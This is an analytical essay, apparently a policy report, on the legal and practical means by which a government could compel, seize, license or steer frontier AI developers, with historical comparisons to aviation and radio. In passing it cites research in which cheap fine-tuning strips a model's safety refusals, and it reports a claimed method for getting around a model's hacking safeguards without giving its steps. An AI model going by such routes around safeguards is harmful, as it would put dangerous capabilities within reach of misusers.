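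A developer's compelled-speech argument is especially weak when its model runs on a classified network, because the public would never see the model's answers, let alone attribute them to the developer. Retaliation may be the better argument, because if officials ordered the retraining in response to the company's criticism of them, the order could be illegal even if weights are not speech. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on a retaliation claim.

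A court would probably suspend a retraining order while it considered these arguments, and appeals could last months. If the government won, the developer would still need time to train and test the new model, and a judge could not easily tell whether the developer was deliberately delaying or having real technical difficulty.

### Deliver the weights

Weights are the most valuable thing the government could demand, because whoever holds them can retrain the model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's models for less than $200. A current frontier model is far larger, and a military would need to check that the altered version still worked reliably. But a government with the weights and competent engineers could try without the developer's consent.

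The government would argue that it is not demanding a new product, because the weights already exist, and that its power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" covers them. The developer has a strong case that it doesn't, because a company that sells access to its model, or licenses a locked copy, doesn't sell the weights with a right to alter them. More importantly, the original Act included a separate power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If "allocate" already meant "take", Congress would hardly have needed that separate power, and letting it expire would have changed little.

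The developer should therefore win, and a judge would have good reason to act before the company hands over the model, because a court can later order officials to delete it but cannot easily confirm that they have deleted every copy.

The government might not need to force the developer to cooperate if it already has a working copy of the model on its own network. It could break the licence and let the developer sue for money afterwards. Companies usually have to bring large claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but rarely orders the government to stop. How practical this is depends on how the copy is protected, since a contractor may host the model in a form that soldiers can use but not open.

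### Seize the company

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike and told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies sued, and 55 days after the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had neither.

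Congress had given Truman two limited powers to take property, one of them the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions for either. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A developer could make the same argument today because the requisition power expired in 1953.

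The other power is still in the law on military conscription. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers facilities that make articles or materials, and a data centre running an AI model does not obviously count as one.

Truman kept control of the steel mills for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, because higher courts suspended a judge's order to return them. He could give the mills back, but a government that controlled an AI developer for eight weeks would have more than enough time to copy its weights, and the company would never regain exclusive control of them.

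Congress could remove most of these obstacles with a new law, which would have to state what property the government may take, including weights and code as well as buildings, and in what circumstances. The government would also have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court made the government pay for the customers a laundry lost while the army was running it, as well as for the use of its building and machines.

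Buying out a whole frontier developer could therefore be very expensive. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request for everything under the Defense Production Act was about $30.4 billion, or roughly 3 per cent of Anthropic's expected valuation. A copy of one model would cost much less, especially if the developer could keep selling the original. A court might value the copy like a licence. A company's value can also fall as soon as investors expect a seizure, so the government and the developer would argue about whether to measure it before or after the threat.

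### Patents and secrecy orders

The US government has two powers over inventions, but neither would let it take a developer's model. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The inventor gets no patent while the order is in force but can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

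A secrecy order stops an invention from spreading, but it gives the state nothing beyond what the patent application already disclosed. It also depends on someone applying for a patent. Developers mostly protect their weights and best training methods by keeping them secret, so officials may have no application to review.

Under section 1498 of the federal judicial code, the government may also use any patented invention without permission, or have a contractor use it. The patent owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. This could help the Pentagon replace a developer, because a rival could use the developer's patented methods in a system for the government. The rival would still lack the model's weights and any know-how not disclosed in the patent.

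The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Mark and Scher consider this a reasonable precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but they see a serious constitutional obstacle. An order forbidding publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume illegal unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

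Courts have rarely tested even the nuclear rules. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, before an appeals court could rule. Equivalent rules for AI would be harder to defend. Bomb design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, but the methods used to build a dangerous model are often the same ones used to build a good translation model, and researchers in many countries already know them.

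Congress could more easily restrict the release of weights than the publication of research papers. If the First Amendment doesn't protect weights, the government would not have to meet the test for prior restraint. But a secrecy law covering either weights or papers would mainly let the government block release. The developer would keep its copy and could still refuse to sell it.

### What the state would have after taking the weights

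A government that received the weights might not have enough computers to run them. American intelligence agencies, for example, were reportedly short of the newest chips in May. The government could rent capacity from cloud companies or use its priority powers to get chips sooner, but both take time if the suitable data centres are full or lack clearance for secret work.

A government that obtained a model's weights would also need the developer's serving software. Free programs can run many published models, but a model with a secret design may need its own code to run quickly, or at all. An order for the weight file alone could leave the government with weeks of engineering work to get the model running, so a sensible order would include the code, the documentation and help from staff.

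Staff are the hardest part of a developer to compel, because an order binds the company but its engineers can resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier developer, argues that the best researchers are the most important to the company and the easiest to lose. Many are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor at once. In the essay's invented scenario, Anthropic delivers a retrained model under compulsion, but the work takes twice as long as usual, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Managers then spend their time rebuilding teams, investors lose confidence, and the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

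Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on engineers having somewhere better to go. If officials pressed every American developer in the same way, changing employers would solve less. Patriotism or good pay would also keep some engineers from leaving. The essay's evidence for the value of a team is stronger. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, yet in early 2026 it had still not caught back up with the top developers.

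A seized copy of a model would lose value quickly; jhallard expects it to fall behind the best commercial models within three months. The model's lead would also shrink during a lawsuit, before the government received anything. If better methods keep halving the computing needed about every eight months, then after six months of litigation a rival could match the disputed model with about 60 per cent of the computing it originally required.

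How much a seized model's age matters depends on its use. An old model can sort spare parts or translate messages for years. In cyber operations, where an opponent may be using something newer, a state would soon want the next model, and only a developer that is still operating can supply it. Seizing weights makes most sense for a government that needs one capability immediately and doesn't expect to need the company's help again.

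### Why officials may prefer to threaten

These limits make a threat more attractive to the government than an order. A threat is easy to make, and if the developer gives in, its staff stay at work and it keeps supplying new models. Rozenshtein quotes Baker, who wrote that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". Legal uncertainty also helps officials, because a developer has to decide whether to give in before it knows if a court would protect it.

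If the government used its power and lost, it would give up much of this advantage, since every developer would then know the limit. That may be one reason Hegseth did not invoke the Act. He had also threatened to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. That was hard to reconcile with threatening to invoke the Act, which implied that the military could not do without Claude. The designation may have been easier to carry out because it needed no cooperation from Anthropic.

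Using the Act was also politically risky. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. A president has reason to take that warning seriously, because Congress must periodically renew the law.

The threat did not work on Anthropic. Other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth made the threat, so their agreement is not evidence that it worked on them. Officials are still pressing AI companies to cooperate. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against those that do not, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

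## How can a state steer a developer without taking it over?

A government can influence what a developer releases, and to whom, without ordering it to supply anything or owning any of its shares. In 2026 US officials did this with export rules, a review of unreleased models and private requests.

### The soft nationalization thesis

Proponents of the soft nationalization thesis, which dates from 2024, expected US officials to pick a policy tool for each new security worry, add stronger ones as the worries grew, and seize companies only as a last resort. They thought the government was unlikely to merge all frontier research into one project like the wartime atomic bomb programme, as some forecasters then expected it to do. They listed thirteen groups of policy tools, including monitoring, contracts, limits on customers, control of research and share ownership.

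They argued that a takeover would remove the competition that had put American companies ahead. It would also be hard to carry out, since some developers, such as Google's, are closely tied to the rest of a huge business. Their best argument was that the government mostly wants specific things, such as keeping a capability away from China, and can get them without owning a company.

These reasons assume that officials are worried but not desperate. A government that believed a rival was months from a decisive weapon would care much less about lawsuits and share prices. The thesis is also hard to refute, because almost anything a government does short of seizure counts as one of the tools. Two of its predictions are easier to test: that control will grow over time, and that Washington will not slow its own developers' research without an agreement that also binds China.

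| Tool | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Military contracts | Four developers in July 2025, more since |
| Early government access to models | Voluntary, under an order of June 2026 |
| Limits on who may use a model | Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lifted after 18 days |
| Approval before release | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in the form of a request |
| Limits on research | A reported request about cryptography, which the NSA disputes |
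| Government shares | Discussed, not bought |
| Government-appointed directors | No public case |
| Seizure | None, and Trump has ruled it out |

Washington was loosening its control over developers until April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good Mythos was at hacking. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules for developers in January 2025, and that May his Commerce Department abandoned a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Most of the new controls came within three months of Anthropic's announcement. Officials seem to have been reacting to one alarming capability more than tightening control gradually.

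### The June order and its 30 days

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its full text. The review has three steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
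2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, not before the release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners-only stage can last. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

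The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it.

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details with developers. They reportedly finished in early August but did not publish the result, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then they had restricted models from two developers.

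### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter banned unlicensed foreign access to the models, even by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, from a copy seen by Bloomberg, that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

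The order reportedly followed a warning from an American company. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that the company told senior officials about a way around the safeguards. The method supposedly gave users the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic thought the danger was much smaller. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and it admitted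 that no developer can yet block every such method. But the government gave it only verbal evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Cybersecurity staff use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. More than a hundred technology executives complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports.

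Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let listed trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to further steps against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

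Anthropic's promise could last much longer than the temporary ban. If it gives officials a say over future releases, the state, as regulator, has gained part of a control right from a company that the Pentagon was replacing as a supplier.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

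Using these powers on a chatbot was new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone in Canada who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power.

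The government's best reply is that access to a model starts to look like an export if it lets a foreign company copy the model's abilities. A rival can do this through distillation, sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for foreign users inside the country, but it doesn't settle whether giving access to users abroad is an export.

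The order's breadth is even harder to defend. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence hardly justifies banning every foreigner, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a ban.

A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to rule on. Officials can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks, get concessions and drop the order before a court rules.

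### The part that cloud companies played

Cloud companies had no known formal role in the June decision, since Lutnick's letter went to Anthropic. But that one letter was enough to interrupt a product that other companies were selling.

Mayer Brown does not name the company that warned officials, so the warning could have come from a cloud company, a rival developer or a worried customer. The company's identity matters in a race because a competitor that can get a model withdrawn by reporting a flaw has a strong reason to look for flaws. Google is both a cloud company and a rival to Anthropic, and its executives were among those who asked the government to lift the ban.

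Cloud companies could have a much larger role in future. If remote access counts as an export, a company hosting a restricted model would need to check the nationality of everyone who uses it. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, even a foreign engineer who maintains the servers might need a licence. A government that wanted to police access would find it easiest to start with cloud companies, because a few of them host models from many developers.

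### OpenAI's restricted release

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported this on 25 June and called it the first such request before a model's release.

OpenAI agreed and began the limited release the next day, after giving the government its partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

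| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| Stated authority | Export law | None, since it was a request |
| Stage | After release | Before release |
| How long the limits lasted | 14 days for the first Mythos users, 18 for everyone else | 12 days from limited release to approval |
| What ended them | Promises from Anthropic | Approval from the administration |

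Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, but public accounts of these two cases credit other officials. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, so those officials were improvising.

After the June letter, many people wondered whether the government was simply punishing Anthropic because it disliked the company. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a sign that the policy was becoming general. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon and still had to wait. The government treated it more gently, making a request instead of threatening prosecution, but OpenAI's model wasn't yet on sale and the company had just seen what had happened to Anthropic.

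Reviewing a model before release also did little to give government users priority access. Defense One (2026) reports that federal customers of OpenAI's enterprise service got GPT-5.6 in August, a month after the public.

### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts, lets an official refuse, and penalizes the company if it goes ahead anyway. The June order does not create such a system, but after the letter to Anthropic, any developer with a powerful new model had good reason to behave as if it did.

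Critics with very different politics have reached this conclusion. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the system "voluntary" in name only, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted involuntary licensing as soon as Trump signed the order.

Just Security focuses more on who benefits from a system that runs on private deals. Leading developers may like it because they have the best access to officials, while smaller companies struggle to become trusted partners. Altman praised the order when it came out, but his complaint about GPT-5.6 three weeks later suggests that even the best-connected developers dislike such a system when it delays their own product.

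*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and sometimes slows them. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the process to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, which makes the claim hard to check. If he is right, the practice seen in the two June cases has become routine, though those cases alone would be thin evidence of a lasting system.

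"Licensing" seems a fair name for the effect on models with strong hacking abilities. The informal version is in some ways worse for developers than a real licence, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process, but it objected to the way officials used the power.

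Fear of misuse explains the June limits better than a desire to stay ahead of China does, although part of that fear was about foreign intelligence services. A government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to take its best models off the market, and RANE warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing ones.

### Could a developer leave the country?

A developer that resents this treatment might consider moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could block the move with powers he already has. To escape American pressure, a company would have to move its chips, money, staff and model weights. If it moved its headquarters but kept renting American data centres, the government could still cut off its access to them.

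Export rules already cover advanced AI chips, and they apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad without selling them. Smuggling wouldn't work, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions. The developer would also find it hard to replace its old chips, since the government can put pressure on any manufacturer that depends on American equipment or software.

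The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block the transactions a developer needs to move abroad, such as leasing an office or opening a bank account. The law lets him freeze property and stop transactions involving foreigners once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Supreme Court limited the law when it ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks the ruling would not protect a developer, because tariffs are taxes and blocking these transactions would be a ban.

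Weights are no longer on a standing export list, but the Commerce Department could still restrict them with another "is informed" letter. The department's legal position would be stronger than it was in June. According to *Harvard Law Review*, it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question releases any technology, but giving someone the weights probably does. A developer could object that emergency economic law exempts "informational materials", but a court might not agree that the exemption covers a file of numbers made for a machine.

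The government would find it harder to stop staff from leaving. Engineers could use their own savings to start again elsewhere, though they would probably fall behind without the old company's chips and files. A company's gradual move abroad might also be difficult to stop, because hiring overseas, building foreign data centres and training the next model there would each look like normal business. Redwood Research expects officials to resist even a gradual move.

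The president can stop a company from leaving without Congress, but would probably need Congress to seize it. Developers therefore have little to gain from threatening to move.

### What a share stake would bring

Trump told *TIME* magazine in September 2026 that he would not nationalise the leading AI developers. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

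In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A company might offer this to win goodwill or to avoid something worse.

A state can own part of a company and still have little control over it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants it had promised the company but not yet handed over. Trump told *TIME* that the stake had made the country about $60 billion. But the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

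The government got nearly the opposite from US Steel two months earlier. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, the government received a "golden share", which pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad. A state's influence over a company can depend far more on the contract that comes with its share than on the percentage it owns.

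An ordinary 5 per cent stake in a developer would give the government votes at shareholder meetings, a share of any dividends and a profit if the share price rose. It would not let the government copy the weights, retrain the model, decide on a release, change the terms of use, get priority access to computing or switch anything off. The government would gain any of the seven control rights only if the contract added it, for example through a golden share over releases.

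Owning a stake in a developer might change the government's behaviour more than the developer's. If the developer is valued at $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake is worth $50 billion, so officials who delayed its next model could reduce the value of public property. They might be lenient with companies in which the state holds shares and stricter with the rest. Altman's idea of an equal stake in every leading developer would reduce favouritism among those companies, but newcomers would still face a regulator that profits from their competitors.

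### The cryptography request

The latest case of pressure was a request, with no published order. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to keep any later work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) dates the request to some weeks before the story appeared.

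VandeHei traces the matter to the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

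OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement that neither confirmed nor denied the request. They said they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries. The companies seem to have been more willing to keep their findings and methods secret than to halt the research.

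On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The two sides may partly disagree about words, since a researcher left out of the small team would experience the new arrangement as a pause, whatever the agency called it. The exact terms of the request will remain uncertain until someone publishes it.

The companies had several reasons to cooperate. They may have agreed that the findings were dangerous, and after June they knew how quickly officials could withdraw a model. The NSA is also hard to refuse because of its influence over them. It uses Anthropic's Mythos, and its director decides which new models the June order covers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the agency. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton and the chairman of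 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

A developer that felt coerced could go to court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors notices about "objectionable" titles. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but the distributors had good reason to treat its advice as an order. To bring a similar case, a developer would have to show that the NSA's request carried a threat, and would start a public fight with an agency whose goodwill it needs.

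If the companies did pause, Washington slowed some of its own developers' research without an agreement with China, and the soft nationalization thesis was partly wrong on that point. Its proponents had allowed for limits on high-risk work that brings little advantage, but cryptography doesn't fit that exception well, since breaking codes is a large part of the NSA's job. Confining the work to a small team in close contact with the agency could preserve the codebreaking advantage for the United States.

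## How quickly did states take over earlier technologies in wartime?

The US government took charge of aircraft production, radio and nuclear fission during the two world wars, but it kept a legal monopoly only over fission. It also moved much faster on fission. The Army was running the bomb programme less than four years after fission was discovered, whereas commercial radio stations operated for about two decades before the Navy took them over.

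Transfer lag is the time between a technology's first working demonstration and a given degree of state involvement. One figure per technology would mislead, because buying a single aeroplane is very different from running every radio station in the country. Four measures separate these steps, and all of them start from the demonstration:

- **Contract lag** ends when a state first agrees to pay for the technology.
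- **Direction lag** ends when officials decide what gets built, or who may operate it.
- **Monopoly lag** ends when the law reserves the technology, or knowledge of it, to the state.
- **Return lag** ends when private owners get it back, if they ever do.

| | Aeroplane | Radio | Nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The Wrights' first flight, December 1903 | Marconi's demonstrations, 1896 | Discovery, December 1938 |
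| Contract lag | 4 years 2 months | About 4 years in Britain, about 7 in the United States | 1 year 2 months |
| Direction lag | About 13½ years | About 20½ years | 3 years 8 months |
| Monopoly lag | No monopoly | About 20½ years, for the war only | 7 years 7 months |
| Return lag | Firms stayed private | About 23½ years | 15 years 8 months, for civilian reactors only |

The fission column differs slightly from the others because the discovery was a laboratory result, not a working device. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Measured from that date, the contract lag is minus 34 months, because the government started paying for the work before it succeeded.

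### Why the first buyer of aeroplanes was slow

Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, first flew on 17 December 1903. In January 1905 they offered their machine to the US military in a letter sent through their congressman. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*, his staff mistakenly sent the letter to the Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification without a covering note. The board was wary of such offers because the War Department had spent $50,000 on a powered aeroplane by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley's aeroplane had crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

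The board turned the Wright brothers down three times before the end of 1905. Britain, France, Germany and Russia were no more interested, according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, a museum website.

The Wrights also made it hard for anyone to check their claims. They feared that a visitor who saw the machine could copy it, so they wanted a signed contract before any demonstration. They did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908, and a British officer who came to Dayton in 1904 saw only photographs. The Army would have had to trust two strangers who said they had done what a famous scientist had just failed to do with public money. An AI developer can let officials try a model without handing over the weights, so a buyer today has much less reason to wait.

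In 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt heard about the Wrights and ordered the Army to investigate. That autumn Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had met the brothers in France, wrote to his commander that it would be "unfortunate" if the US Army were not the first to acquire an American invention that "unquestionably has military value". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits his letter with persuading the Army to press the board. Lahm worried about foreign buyers but did not name any enemy that was about to get ahead.

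The U.S. Army published its requirements for an aeroplane on 23 December 1907 and signed a contract with the Wrights on 10 February 1908, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright Brothers, 1907*. The machine had to carry two people, stay up for an hour and average 40 miles an hour, according to the Army's account. During the trials in September 1908, a propeller cracked and the aeroplane crashed, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge and badly injuring Orville Wright. The Army bought a Wright aeroplane in August 1909 for $25,000, plus a $5,000 bonus for speed.

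### The patent pool of 1917

The government did not direct American aircraft manufacturing until the First World War. By then several manufacturers knew how to build aircraft, but two companies held patents that mattered to all of them. The Wrights had patented a way of keeping an aeroplane level by twisting its wings, and they claimed the patent also covered the wing flaps used by their rival Glenn Curtiss. Orville Wright won a lawsuit over this claim in 1914. Curtiss then made a small change to his controls, which forced the Wright company to sue again, and Orville sold the company.

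*Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that the successor company, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 per aeroplane and sometimes got it. Some manufacturers hesitated to take government contracts because they feared a lawsuit. In January 1917, with war approaching, the secretaries of war and the navy asked the industry to settle the dispute.

The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed that manufacturers pool their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, companies that joined could expect large orders. If they refused, the government could condemn their patents, taking them in return for compensation, and Congress passed legislation for that purpose. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to the pool in June 1917 and got contracts worth millions of dollars. On 24 July, the companies set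 up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run the pool, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

The association's members let one another use their aircraft patents and paid $200 for each aeroplane they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of that, less than a seventh of what it had been demanding. Curtiss received $40, and the association received the remaining $25. By 1933 the Wright and Curtiss companies had collected $2 million each, while all other patent holders together had received $360,000. The Wright share went to the brothers' successors, because Wilbur had died in 1912 and Orville had sold his interest.

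Historians disagree about whether the government was solving a real problem. *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that officials invented the patent crisis to get patented technology cheaply. In a summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (2014), Katznelson and Howells point out that even after the Wrights won in court, they never stopped Curtiss's factory from working. They put the royalty for the Wright patent at 1 per cent, although Congress treated 5 per cent as fair for enemy-owned patents that same year.

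Their evidence shows that patents had not shut down the industry. It is less convincing on whether the patents deterred anyone, because a manufacturer can turn down an order for fear of a lawsuit even if nobody ever files one. In both accounts, the threat of government action pushed the royalties down, and the government never had to condemn a patent.

Afterwards the companies still owned their factories and designs, and a three-person arbitration board decided which new patents deserved royalties. The military had great influence as the main customer, but lost its wartime hold over production when it cancelled its orders after the armistice. The pool lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department had it dissolved for restricting competition.

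### Radio and the supplier that would not sell

Guglielmo Marconi showed his wireless telegraph to British officials in 1896. Army and navy officers watched his trials on Salisbury Plain, and British forces took wireless sets to the Boer War in 1899, according to the South African Military History Society. The Italian Navy was the first to buy Marconi's system (Marconi Heritage, *The Marconi Company*). The British Admiralty followed in 1900 with a contract for 32 sets, and by March 1901 it had fitted wireless to 36 ships, according to Hansard (1901), the record of Parliament. The Royal Navy could judge wireless better than the US Army could judge the Wrights' airplane, partly because one of its captains, Henry Jackson, had been building similar equipment.

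The US Navy tested Marconi's sets in 1899, and two warships exchanged messages at distances of up to 36.5 miles. The Navy liked the equipment but objected to the terms. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), the Navy's own account, quotes the company's refusal to sell two sets for trial. The company instead offered to equip at least twenty cruisers for £2,000 a year. Its standard lease also forbade communication with ships that used another company's equipment. The Navy rejected this immediately, waited two years for something better, and installed German sets on many of its ships in 1903. As in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the supplier wanted a continuing say over how the customer used its product, and the customer went elsewhere.

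The Navy also knew how to run the commercial stations before it took them over. It had started designing its own receivers in 1913, and by January 1917 it was operating 55 shore stations.

The legal power for that takeover was nearly five years old. The U.S. Congress (1912) had required every radio licence to state that the president could close a station, or let the government use it, "in time of war or public peril or disaster". The owner would receive just compensation. President Woodrow Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany. His *Executive Order No. 2585* (White House, 1917) gave the Navy the stations it needed "to the exclusion of any other control or use" and allowed it to close the rest. The Navy took over 59 commercial stations.

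### The failed bid for a permanent radio monopoly

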